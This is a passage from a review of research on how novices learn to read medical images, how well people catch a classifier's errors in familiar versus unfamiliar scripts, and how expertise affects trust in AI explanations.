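The novices also became more willing to call a mammogram abnormal. Hits rose from about 57% to 71%, but false alarms also rose, from about 46% to 57%, as calculated from the group averages. Counting only the cancers they caught would greatly overstate how well the training worked.

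Raat and colleagues then looked separately at the nine people whose scores had tended to rise during training. These "learners" improved significantly on the test, by 0.21. Simulated people who answered at random showed no such gain when divided the same way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But someone who became more motivated over the nine sessions would also score higher in both training and the final test, without having learned anything about mammograms.

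Novices may also learn something different from what radiologists know. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained 60 novices for four days. On each trial, the novices saw a normal X-ray beside one with a tumour. They had to choose the one with the tumour and click where they thought the tumour was, and they got feedback on both answers. When tested on single X-rays, they began at chance and reached a d′ of about 0.8 on new images.

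Sha and colleagues also showed novices parts of the X-rays. When they removed only the tumour, the novices could not tell which new images had come from patients with cancer. Some novices also saw cutouts of just the tumour and a little surrounding tissue, and they improved on these, even when the cutouts came from new images. They had therefore learned to spot local contrast rather than the general look of an unhealthy lung, perhaps because the training drew their attention to the tumour.

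### Many examples or many repetitions

Learners with limited time can study a few examples repeatedly or many examples fewer times each. Sha and colleagues compared these approaches by training one group on 30 normal X-rays and 30 showing cancer, and another group on 60 of each, with the same total number of trials. The table shows average d′ after training, weighted by the number of people in each experiment.

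| Images tested | 30 of each kind (36 people) | 60 of each kind (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| New images | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Repetition helped novices with the images they had studied but gave them no advantage on new ones. Testing them only on their training images would have led to the wrong conclusion that repetition teaches more. Sha and colleagues conclude that the two schedules transfer about equally well. But with groups this small, the comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

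Other studies found that more varied training helps people learn. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained novices to find broken hips. Sha and colleagues report that, across the six experiments, training on more images led to better performance on new ones. In *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, one group saw six new photographs of each person on every trial, while another kept seeing the same six. The first group was better at recognising the faces later.

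Varied examples probably help because they show how much a thing can change and still be the same thing, which a single neat example of *mūru* cannot show.

### What feedback adds

Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier (2023), in *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images*, studied how feedback and natural ability work together. Participants saw three white blood cells at a time and had to pick the cancerous one, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They first saw six labelled examples of each kind, then did 60 trials that went from easy to hard.

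The participants also took two tests with invented objects. In the first, they memorised six Greebles and picked them out from others. In the second, they judged whether two objects shown one after the other were the same. Smithson and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of general object recognition ability.

In the first study, 80 people got feedback on only the first 10 trials, and their object recognition ability had almost no correlation with how well they classified cells (r = .03). The second study had 122 people in each of two conditions. The correlation was .11 with feedback on the first 10 trials, but .26 (95% interval .10 to .43) with feedback on all 60, so people with better object recognition did learn more when they got feedback throughout.

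Smithson and colleagues think that people start with a simple rule and need feedback to find out when it stops working. People could identify the cancerous cell by its size in nine of the first ten trials, but in only a third of those in the second half. Someone who learned to pick the biggest cell and then got no more feedback had no reason to change. With continued feedback, people could switch to comparing each cell with cells they remembered, and being good at recognizing objects may help with that.

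The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. Smithson and colleagues calculate that the data are about eight times as likely if full feedback strengthens the link as if it does not, which they call moderate evidence. A conventional test of the difference between the correlations, .26 and .11, gives a p-value of about .23. The study was also not designed to identify which strategies people used.

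Full feedback improved accuracy modestly, to an average of 66% on the last 50 trials, compared with 61% for people whose feedback had stopped. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 9.5 points. In a third study, 51 people who got neither examples nor feedback did much worse. They were right 30% of the time, no better than guessing.

People can still improve without feedback if they only have to tell things apart. Bustos, Montefusco-Siegmund and colleagues (2025), in *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, trained Spanish speakers to judge whether two complex Kanji (characters used in Japanese writing) were the same. Over six sessions without feedback, average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.03 to 2.13. The 16 people who came back for a final session could also apply the skill to new Kanji.

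That average is inflated, because Bustos and colleagues excluded anyone whose d′ had not risen by at least 0.4 by the fifth training session. They reasoned that, without feedback, these people were probably not trying. The training also used printed characters, which looked the same each time except that the second one was turned on its side, so people learned to tell Kanji apart without learning how much a character can vary in handwriting. People can judge whether two pictures match without knowing any category names, but they can't learn which cells doctors call cancerous unless someone tells them.

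### How people's eyes move as they learn

A person searching a large image can miss a target by never looking at it, or by looking straight at it and not recognising it. Papesh, Hout and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking as a Lens into Expertise Development in Visual Search*, used eye tracking to separate these errors in 31 students, who came in once a week to search cluttered scenes for small ripple-like distortions. The students practised on cutouts from the scenes, then searched rings of five cutouts and finally whole scenes, with feedback throughout.

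When participants missed a distortion among the five cutouts, they had usually looked at it without recognising it (84% of misses). When they missed one in a whole scene, they had usually not looked at it (75% of misses). Practice at recognising small patches may therefore do little for someone whose main problem is knowing where to look.

By the third session, the students looked at areas of the display for about 80 milliseconds less than in the first. Papesh and colleagues take this as an early sign of expertise, because experts also recognise what they see more quickly. They write in their abstract that detection improved too, but report little change in performance over the three sessions in their results. The students trained and tested on the same images, so they may have looked for less time partly because they remembered the images.

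In an earlier experiment by Papesh and colleagues, people searched for ordinary objects over 14 sessions and became faster and more accurate. Three sessions may have been too few for accuracy to improve on the harder scenes. The researchers plan to report separately on how well the students retained the skill and whether it transferred.

### How long the gains last and how far they spread

The best evidence suggests that the gains fade quickly. When Raat and colleagues tested their novices again after 7 to 10 days without mammograms, average d′ had fallen to 0.26, slightly below where it started. Even the nine learners kept only about a third of their gain, and the remaining gain was no longer significant. Among radiologists, too, the ability to judge a mammogram at a glance is related to how many cases they read in a year, not to how many years they have worked.

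Gains can last longer than this. In other experiments, people who practised recognising particular faces still did better about a year later. But most studies of medical images do not test whether gains last. DiGirolamo and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, and Sha and colleagues tested theirs on the last training day.

How close novices come to working experts depends heavily on the images. The table compares d′ scores, with those for radiologists and for Hegdé's novices taken from Raat and colleagues. The comparisons are rough because the novices and radiologists saw different images in different experiments.

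| Task | Trained novices | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, half-second look | 0.43 (Raat and colleagues' nine learners) | 0.88 to 1.14 for visible tumours |
| Chest X-rays | about 0.8 (Sha and colleagues) | 2.5 with unlimited time |
| Mammograms, unlimited time | 2.5 (Hegdé, obvious tumours only) | 1.9 |

Hegdé's novices seem to have done better than radiologists after only about 600 trials, but they only had to find obvious tumours, and they trained until they reached a set standard. Chen and colleagues' five best novices classified about 90% of hip X-rays correctly, about as well as qualified radiologists, but these were the top performers, and novices could already do better than chance on the task before training. Novices do much worse than radiologists on harder images. After four days of training, Sha and colleagues' novices were no more likely to report cancer in X-rays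 with the faintest tumours than in X-rays with none.

Short training can bring some novices close to experts on one narrow decision about fairly clear images. A radiologist also has to recognise many kinds of abnormality, including rare ones. Most screening scans contain no cancer, whereas 60% of the mammograms in Raat and colleagues' test came from the abnormal groups.

The benefits of training carry over most reliably to new examples of what people studied. Even changing how the same images look can reduce the benefit. Sha and colleagues describe an experiment by Sowden and colleagues in which novices spent four days learning to find tiny calcium deposits in mammograms. When the researchers then swapped light and dark in the images, the novices did worse than on the day before, though still better than on their first day.

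None of these experiments tested whether training on one class of material helps with a very different one, such as owls and then X-rays, so they cannot show whether forensic examiners' advantage on unfamiliar objects comes from practice. Smithson and colleagues' results suggest that talent plays some part in learning, but a correlation of .26 means the ability they measured accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's scores. To separate the effects of practice and talent, researchers would have to train randomly chosen novices on fingerprints for months, then test them and an untrained group on objects that neither had seen.

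## Judging a classifier's outputs in a familiar and an unfamiliar script

In a 2022 study, Ford and Keane had the same 96 people check a classifier's labels for handwritten Arabic and Kannada numerals. The participants caught 77% of its errors in the familiar Arabic numerals and 43% in the unfamiliar Kannada ones. Every label came with an example-based explanation, which shows training examples beside a model's output to indicate why the model gave it.

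### How the system finds its examples

The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a model that learns to detect visual features and labels an image by the features it contains. Such a network gives no reason for its labels. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore built a "twin system", which pairs a network with a simpler program that explains the network's label by finding similar images in the same training data.

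The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar, because two images can share features that had no effect on the label. The program first takes the network's activations, which are numbers showing how strongly each feature is present. It then works out how much each feature contributed to the label:

contribution = activation × weight linking the feature to the predicted class

The program does the same for every training image and picks the ones whose contributions are closest to those of the new image. These are the new image's nearest neighbours, and people in the studies with handwritten digits saw three of them.

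Suppose a handwritten 6 strongly activates a feature for a closed loop (0.9) and another for a tail at the top (0.8), and the network labels it 0. For the class 0, the loop might have a weight of 2 and the tail a weight of 0.1, which gives contributions of 1.8 and 0.08. The program will then look for training images in which a loop counted heavily and almost ignore the tail, although the tail is what tells a person that the digit is a 6. (The numbers are invented, and real features seldom have such neat descriptions.)

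Keane and Kenny (2019) show a real case of this error in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*. The network labelled a 6 as 0, and the three neighbours were zeros that looked like sixes. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that weighting by the predicted class leads the program to neighbours from that class. The examples are therefore the best available evidence for the label, even when the label is wrong.

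To check the pairing, Kenny and Keane had the simpler program label test images itself and counted how often it agreed with the network. On handwritten digits, agreement was 99.99% with contributions and 99.6% with activations alone. In one test on small colour photographs, the figures were 99.7% and 81%. Some of this agreement is built in, because the contributions already depend on the class the network chose. Even when agreement is high, only tests on people can show whether the examples help anyone.

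### Familiar digits, with and without examples

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten Arabic numerals. Participants rated their agreement that each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some saw each image's three nearest neighbours beside it, while others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so the screens looked much the same. The researchers also varied the share of labels that were wrong.

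| Experiment | Share of labels wrong | Rating of wrong labels, with neighbours | Rating of wrong labels, with unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (165 people) | 3%, 30% or 60% | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Second (184 people) | 4%, 12%, 20% or 28% | 1.40 | 1.24 |

In both experiments, participants rated errors as more correct with the neighbours, but only by about 0.2 points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0 to 0.4 points and 0.05 to 0.3 points. Ratings of correct labels hardly changed.

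Ford and colleagues suggest that people can see from the neighbours that the network is consistent and has learned from odd-looking data. If so, people may have found the mistake more understandable without thinking it was correct. The average rating for the wrong labels stayed below 2, so most people must still have thought they were wrong.

Showing neighbours did not significantly affect trust in the system as a whole, but the error rate clearly did. In the first experiment, trust was highest among people who saw 3% errors, and it was about as low at 30% as at 60%. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), a journal article on the same method and range of error rates, reports three user studies.

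### The same people with two scripts

All those participants could read the digits. To find out what happens when people can't read them, Ford and Keane trained the network separately on each script. It was right about 96% of the time on both, so they had to run it several times to collect enough errors. They chose 21 items per script, 12 with the right label and 9 with a wrong one, so 43% of the labels were wrong, about ten times the network's usual rate.

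Ford and Keane matched the two sets using a computer measure of how similar two images are in structure. They compared each item with its class prototype, here an average image of the digit. They did the same for the neighbours and found no significant difference between the scripts.

The participants were native English speakers living in the US, the UK or Ireland. Each judged both scripts in separate blocks, and block order made no difference. Before each block, participants saw the prototype and name of each digit and learned that people write the symbols in different ways. They then saw each image with the network's label and three neighbours, and rated how correct the label was and how helpful they found the explanation.

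| Measure | Arabic, right label | Arabic, wrong label | Kannada, right label | Kannada, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How correct the label seemed (1–5) | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| How helpful the explanation seemed (1–5) | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |
| Time per item | 11.5 s | 15.4 s | 13.3 s | 15.4 s |
| Judged correctly, leaving out neutral ratings | 99.7% | 77% | 90% | 43% |

The ratings of right and wrong labels differed by 2.65 points for Arabic numerals but only 1.11 for Kannada. For the last row, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and 1 or 2 as flagging it as an error.

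If a flagged error counts as a hit and a flagged correct label as a false alarm, these percentages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.4 for Arabic and 1.1 for Kannada. The Arabic figure is imprecise because it depends on just four false alarms, but the difference is very large. People were much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones in the script they could not read, though still well above guessing.

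In both scripts, people also leaned towards accepting labels. Someone with a d′ of 1.1 who favoured neither answer would catch about 71% of the Kannada errors, but would also flag 29% of the correct labels. The 43% therefore partly reflects a reluctance to call a label wrong.

### Helpfulness, time and trust

People rated the explanations for wrong Kannada labels 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, even though they missed more than half of those errors. Ford and Keane conclude that explanations can mislead in this setting and that helpfulness ratings seem to follow how easy the task is.

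Ease doesn't explain all of the helpfulness ratings. Participants found errors much easier to spot in Arabic than in Kannada, yet rated the explanations for Arabic errors as slightly less helpful (3.49). The helpfulness ratings follow the correctness ratings more closely, with the four kinds of item in the same order on both. Participants may have called an explanation helpful when the neighbours seemed to support the label. Because they gave both ratings on the same page, one may also have influenced the other. Either way, the helpfulness score is a poor measure of whether the examples helped participants find errors.

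Ford and Keane also write that people tended to see wrong Kannada labels as correct and decided this quickly. People did lean towards seeing them as correct, but only just, since the average rating was 3.15 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. The times don't support the claim that they decided quickly. People spent 15.4 seconds on wrong Kannada labels, as long as on wrong Arabic ones and longer than on correct labels in either script. These times also include the helpfulness rating, so they don't show how long people took to decide about the label.

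Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the scripts, which Ford and Keane found surprising. But participants can only lose trust over errors they notice or think they notice. If neutral ratings are left out, participants would have flagged about 33% of the Arabic labels and 24% of the Kannada ones. Both rates are high, and in the earlier experiment trust was about the same at 30% errors as at 60%, so a large difference in trust was unlikely whatever the effect of familiarity.

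### What a reviewer's flags are worth

In the study, 43% of the labels were wrong, but in normal use the network gets about 4% wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of its outputs, 4 of them wrong, and performs like the average participant did on Kannada numerals. The reviewer would catch 43% of the 4 errors, or 1.7, and would also flag 9.9% of the 96 correct labels (109 in 1,097), or 9.5.

| Per 100 outputs with 4 errors | Arabic | Kannada |
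|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Correct labels flagged | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Total flagged | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 90% | 15% |
| Errors among the accepted labels | 0.9 of 96.6 | 2.3 of 88.7 |

Nearly every flag in the familiar script is worth following up, but in the unfamiliar one, Kannada, the reviewer flags about 11 items and fewer than 2 are errors. Most of the Kannada flags are wrong mainly because errors are rare. With the study's mix of items, about 76% of them would have been right, so a test with many errors can make a reviewer look far more useful than they would be in practice.

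The Kannada reviewer's verdicts would be right about 88 times out of 100, compared with 96 for someone who simply accepted everything. The review still has some value if someone who reads Kannada then checks the flagged items. That person would check 11 items instead of 100 and would find 1.7 of the 4 errors. Without such a person, acting on the flags would do more harm than good.

These figures leave out neutral ratings. With 96 people and 12 correct items per script, there should have been 1,152 ratings of correct labels in each script. Ford and Keane counted 1,144 for Arabic and 1,097 for Kannada, so presumably about 8 ratings for Arabic and 55 for Kannada were neutral. They don't give the counts for wrong labels, where neutral ratings were probably more common.

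Suppose that a quarter of the ratings of wrong Kannada labels were neutral. If the reviewer accepted every item they were unsure about, they would flag about 10 items, including 1.3 errors. If they flagged all of those items instead, they would flag about 16, including 2.3 errors. In both cases, only about one flag in seven or eight would mark a real error, so the main result does not depend on how the reviewer treats neutral ratings.

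The calculation also assumes that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. In Ford and colleagues' experiment with familiar digits, wrong labels got an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong and 1.93 when 30% were, which suggests that rare errors stood out more. But the experiment had only 30 items, so 3% was a single error. The difference may come from the particular image people saw, so it is not a good basis for adjusting the figures.

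Finally, the errors a reviewer meets would have to be about as hard to spot as the nine in the study. An error that nobody could miss and one that even a fluent reader would accept would change the results in opposite directions.

### Unfamiliar or simply harder?

The same people judged both scripts, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap, though the images might explain some of it. Ford and Keane matched the items by how closely they resembled the prototype of a digit, but spotting an error also depends on how closely an image resembles a different digit. If the Kannada digits in the study look more alike than the Arabic ones, anyone would find wrong labels harder to spot.

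Ninety-six participants is a reasonable number, but they all judged the same nine errors per script, so the result also depends on which images were used. If the share of people who catch an error typically varied by 25 percentage points from one image to another, the 34-point gap between the scripts would have a margin of error of about 25 points in either direction. Familiarity would still probably explain most of the gap, but the gap could be much larger or smaller with other images.

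A similar study with photographs shows that the choice of images can matter a lot. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) showed 163 people 24 misclassified photographs of familiar things such as snails and lemons. Each came with one training example, and in half the cases a box marked the part of the image that mattered most to the network. Two groups saw the boxes on different halves of the photographs. Because one set of photographs got higher ratings in general, testing only one group would have suggested that the boxes made errors look more correct, while testing only the other would have suggested that they made errors look less correct.

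Kenny, Delaney and Keane could correct for this by swapping the two sets between groups, but Ford and Keane could not, because an Arabic numeral can't be shown in Kannada.

An "error" is also sometimes debatable. In one photograph, the network labelled a pie decorated with lemons "lemon", but the dataset's label was "pot pie". Some of the Arabic numerals may have been similarly ambiguous, which could be why people missed 23% of the errors in a script they have read all their lives.

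Testing people who read Kannada would help with all these problems. If they caught about 77% of the Kannada errors, the items would be about as hard as the Arabic ones, and unfamiliarity would account for the English speakers' difficulty. If they caught only 55%, much of the gap would come from the images. To test directly whether experience is the cause, researchers could also teach Kannada numerals to a randomly chosen half of a group of English speakers, using many handwritten versions, and compare the two halves.

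Ford and Keane suggest that people do better with familiar digits because they have learned to chunk the variations within a class, and so know where its limits are. The idea fits the results, but they did not measure chunking, even indirectly. Chase and Simon, by contrast, inferred chunks from the pauses between the pieces that a player put down.

Other explanations fit equally well. Participants saw the Kannada prototypes before the block began, so they may have had trouble remembering several new symbols and their names. They may also have relied on the neighbours, which the system had selected for their resemblance to the image. Someone who knows that a 6 has a tail can still doubt the system's answer after seeing three odd-looking zeros, but someone new to Kannada sees four similar shapes and has little reason to object.

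### Whether the examples helped

Ford and Keane conclude that explanatory examples help people judge correct labels in an unfamiliar script, but did not make people more accurate at identifying errors there. The study cannot support either conclusion, because every item came with an explanation. It therefore can't show how many of the Kannada errors people would have caught without the examples. The earlier experiments with familiar digits did include people who saw no real explanation, but their results may not carry over to a script that people can't read.

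In their 2025 study, Ford and Keane partly repeated the Kannada test with 98 new participants, again all native English speakers. They randomly assigned participants to see neighbours chosen by the original method or by a new one that favours more typical members of the class. Everyone judged 36 Kannada items, half with wrong labels.

| Kannada numerals with the original kind of neighbours | 2022 study | 2025 study |
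|---|---|---|
| Rating of right labels (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.35 |
| Rating of wrong labels (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 43% | 50% |

People again mostly accepted the right labels and were unsure about the wrong ones. They did somewhat better than in 2022, perhaps because Ford and Keane used partly different digits and new images. In the 2025 group that saw the original kind of neighbours, 65% of all judgements were right and 21% were wrong. The remaining 14% were presumably neutral, which suggests neutral ratings are common enough to matter when people judge Kannada.

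The new choice of neighbours lowered the average rating of wrong labels to 2.49, so the examples people see affect their judgement. But this study also had no Kannada readers and no group without examples, so although it shows that one kind of example can be better than another, it doesn't show that either is better than none. Both Kannada studies come from the same two researchers, and a repeat by another laboratory would make the result more secure.

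*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a study of machine translation, came closer to measuring what the help adds. In it, 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. They decided whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed checking by a bilingual person. Half the translations were good enough to share.

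Participants in the translation study were better at recognising good translations than bad ones, just as people were better at recognising correct Kannada labels than wrong ones. People judging familiar Arabic numerals had the same tendency, so this alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the cause. The translation study also had no comparison with a language the participants could read.

Its design does avoid two weaknesses of the Kannada studies. Ki and colleagues first had five bilingual people judge the translations and kept those on which the five largely agreed, so a competent reader could probably do the task. They also asked participants to decide once without help and again with one of four kinds of feedback about the translation's quality. Decisions improved with three of the four. Some of that improvement could come from taking a second look, since nobody answered twice without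 feedback, but a second look can't explain the differences between the kinds of feedback.

*When more precision is worse* (2026), a study of railway scenes, also separates the person's own judgement from the examples. Participants see a scene and the AI's decision that it is "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and say whether the decision is correct. Another screen adds five example images, and participants rate how well the AI has done its job. With Kannada numerals, researchers could ask on both screens whether the label is correct, and have a second group answer twice without examples. The difference between the groups would show whether the examples help people find errors or lead them to accept wrong labels.

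## How subject knowledge and knowledge of machine learning change the way people read outputs

The English speakers in Ford and Keane's study missed more than half of a classifier's errors in Kannada numerals, probably in large part because they did not know the script. But readers of a model's outputs also differ in how much they know about machine learning and the particular tool. People who know the subject matter tend to trust a model less. Knowledge of machine learning has less consistent effects. In one study, experienced data scientists were more sceptical of an explanation tool than beginners, but in another, AI students were more impressed by unexplained numbers than other people were.

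### Subject, machine learning and tool

Subject knowledge is knowledge of the domain, such as which butterflies look alike or how a collapsed lung appears on an X-ray. Knowledge of machine learning covers how models learn from data and how they tend to fail. Tool knowledge is narrower and includes what the colours and numbers on one system's display mean and which cases that system usually gets wrong.

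An entomologist who does not know what a neural network is may see at once that one has given a butterfly the wrong name, while a computing student who could build the network may not notice the mistake. A nurse who has used the same alarm system for years may know which of its warnings to ignore without being able to say how it works.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, divide users' knowledge slightly differently, into domain, data analysis and AI knowledge. They count understanding explanation methods as part of AI knowledge, but people can have one without the other. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied expert data scientists who rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5.4 out of 7 on average, but their familiarity with tools for interpreting models at 4.3. Even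 after a tutorial on one such tool, some could not work out how it calculated its values.

To separate the effects of subject knowledge from those of machine-learning knowledge, researchers would need to compare people who have both, only one, or neither. Most studies vary one kind of knowledge without controlling for the other.

### Insect specialists and an unreliable classifier

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and their relatives, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. The name was right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. About half the 111 people in the analysis had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The others knew little or nothing about insects, though most were studying computing.

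Half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy either way, but it made a large difference to the specialists. Specialists who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, as 21 of the 28 described in their comments. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the system was improving. Only 8 reported a slight rise. One of them noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes "were too scandalous".

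A classifier that is wrong more than half the time deserves little trust, so the specialists' knowledge helped them overall. But those who saw the errors first were slow to change their minds, and might keep ignoring a system after its developers had fixed it. Order would probably matter less in practice, since real systems rarely make all their mistakes in a row.

Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices kept trusting the system because they could not see its errors. This fits the earlier experiments with familiar digits, in which people who could spot the errors trusted the classifier less when it made more of them.

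The explanations may also have misled the novices. The highlight on each photograph supposedly showed which part of the animal the classifier had used, but an entomologist on the team had drawn it by hand, marking the parts she would use herself. Even a wrong name therefore came with a highlight in a sensible place. When a real classifier makes a mistake, it may highlight a leaf in the background, which could alert even someone who knows nothing about insects.

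The computing students overtrusted the system despite their training. The study did not compare them with novices from other fields, so the training may still have helped a little.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people with more subject knowledge trusted an AI decision aid less. The researchers conclude that explanations may be overrated for people who know little about the subject but are vital for those who know a lot.

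Lower trust improves people's judgement when the system is as bad as Nourani and colleagues' classifier, but worsens it when the system is nearly always right. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues that businesses and hospitals care mainly about how well people do the task, and that this is less well understood than trust.

### Doctors who get advice on X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment comparing physicians who were experts in the task with physicians who were not. The non-experts benefited considerably from correct AI advice that came with an explanation, and the effects differed in size between the two groups. Physicians also rated advice from an AI as better than advice from a human.

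This seems to contradict Bayer and colleagues' view that explanations matter little to people with low expertise. But a physician who is not an expert at reading X-rays still knows a lot about lungs and disease, and can often follow an explanation that a lay person could not. Non-experts also have more room to improve, because experts get more cases right without help.

A gain from correct advice is only part of what a hospital needs to know, because some advice will be wrong. A reader's overall accuracy is

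accuracy = a × C + (1 − a) × W

where a is the share of advice that is correct, C is the reader's accuracy when the advice is correct, and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. The table applies this to two readers, using invented figures in the first three rows. It assumes that the cases on which the AI is wrong are no harder than the rest.

| | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 60% | 85% |
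| Accuracy with correct advice (C) | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice (W) | 30% | 75% |
| Overall, if 90% of advice is correct | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Overall, if 47.5% of advice is correct | 56% | 82% |

With a good system, the non-expert gains almost 20 points and the expert only 3.5. With a system as inaccurate as the insect classifier, both do worse than they would alone. Overall accuracy with one system doesn't show how the same readers would do with a better or worse one. To show that, researchers have to report the results for correct and wrong advice separately.

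An AI may make errors on cases that are also hard for people, so non-experts might do worse on those cases than they do on average. Experts may be able to overrule the AI on some of them, but not if the difficulty lies in the image itself.

The kind of explanation that helps may also depend on a doctor's experience. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. In the only study it found on subject expertise, more expert radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. For less expert radiologists, the colouring mattered more, and they did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps whose colours had specific meanings. One study is too little to base a design on, but it suggests that an average over all radiologists could hide opposite results.

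### AI students and unlabelled numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in AI. Both groups watched videos of three simulated robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but commented on them differently. One gave its reasons in plain English. Another only announced each move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

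Nobody told the participants what the numbers were or how the program used them. The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how much reward each possible action will bring. The program picks the action with the highest value, so a reader who knew this and which number went with which action could tell which move the robot would choose, but not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and how understandable they seemed, and overall preferred the robot that gave reasons. The AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = .011), although they found it harder to understand (p = .002). The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

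Participants also explained their rankings in writing. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and thought they could use them to find faults. Some of the online workers reasoned that anything so hard to understand must be clever. One who had failed to understand the output wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent". All three robots ran on the same algorithm, so the numbers were not evidence that one was smarter.

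Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and the AI students more so. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about twice those of the other group. On intelligence alone, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked this robot (p = .18), but the students ranked the announcing robot lower (p = .031). They may have been unimpressed by a robot that only stated the obvious.

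"Unwarranted" also doesn't fit every student, because a small minority correctly worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. Because participants only ranked the robots, the study shows what impressed them but not whether they would have made mistakes. Researchers could test that by asking people to predict the robot's next move from the numbers and say how sure they were.

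### Data scientists and a tool for explaining models

Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP, a popular tool that shows how much each input feature added to or subtracted from a model's prediction. The model predicted which *Titanic* passengers survived. Participants thought aloud while exploring the data, answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and were then interviewed.

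The experts started with their own ideas about the data and used SHAP mainly to check them. They skimmed the plots, asked how the tool worked, and often wrote their own code instead. The novices studied the plots closely, built their understanding around them, and trusted SHAP more than their own intuition.

Both approaches led to mistakes. Several experts noticed possible biases in the outputs and blamed SHAP, when the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two experts saw that SHAP had helped to reveal the problem. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and thought that an individual prediction fitted this pattern. Women were far more likely to survive, as another novice read from the plots. Anyone who knew the history of the disaster would have had a reason to look again, so a little subject knowledge could have helped the first novice catch the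 error.

On the ten questions, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a gap of less than one question. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to the novices' more thorough reading of the plots, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in the novices' favour to 8 points in the experts' favour, so the experts may well be as good as the novices or better. The two groups were almost equally confident, at about 6 out of 7.

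All the participants, including the "experts", were between 21 and 30, and Naqvi and colleagues separated the groups mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. People with 20 years' experience might use the tool differently.

*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports almost the opposite attitudes. People with several years of data science experience were more confident about interpreting explanations and found the tools easier to understand. Less experienced people doubted that SHAP, or a similar tool called LIME, would help them find problems in a system they were building. But when the researchers planted faults in a system, only two participants found one using SHAP, and only one participant did using LIME.

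The two studies may disagree because they gave participants different tasks. Novices who have had a tutorial on SHAP may enjoy using it to explore the *Titanic* data, where they can easily find a story in the plots, but find it much less useful for tracking down an unknown fault. In the review of saliency maps, the difference between AI experts and less experienced people also depended on the task. Experts relied on the maps more when looking for realistic bugs, but they benefited no more than lay people in a simple classification task.

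People can rate explanations highly even when nobody has tested whether the explanations help. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten machine-learning novices and ten experts use DashAI, a program for building models without code, to produce and interpret three kinds of explanation, including one based on SHAP. At least 80% succeeded at each task, and on average they rated the explanations useful and accurate.

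With 20 people, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The novices rated the explanations more highly than the experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .082). The novices also seemed more trusting, though the answers to the trust questions were not very consistent with one another (their reliability score was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.7).

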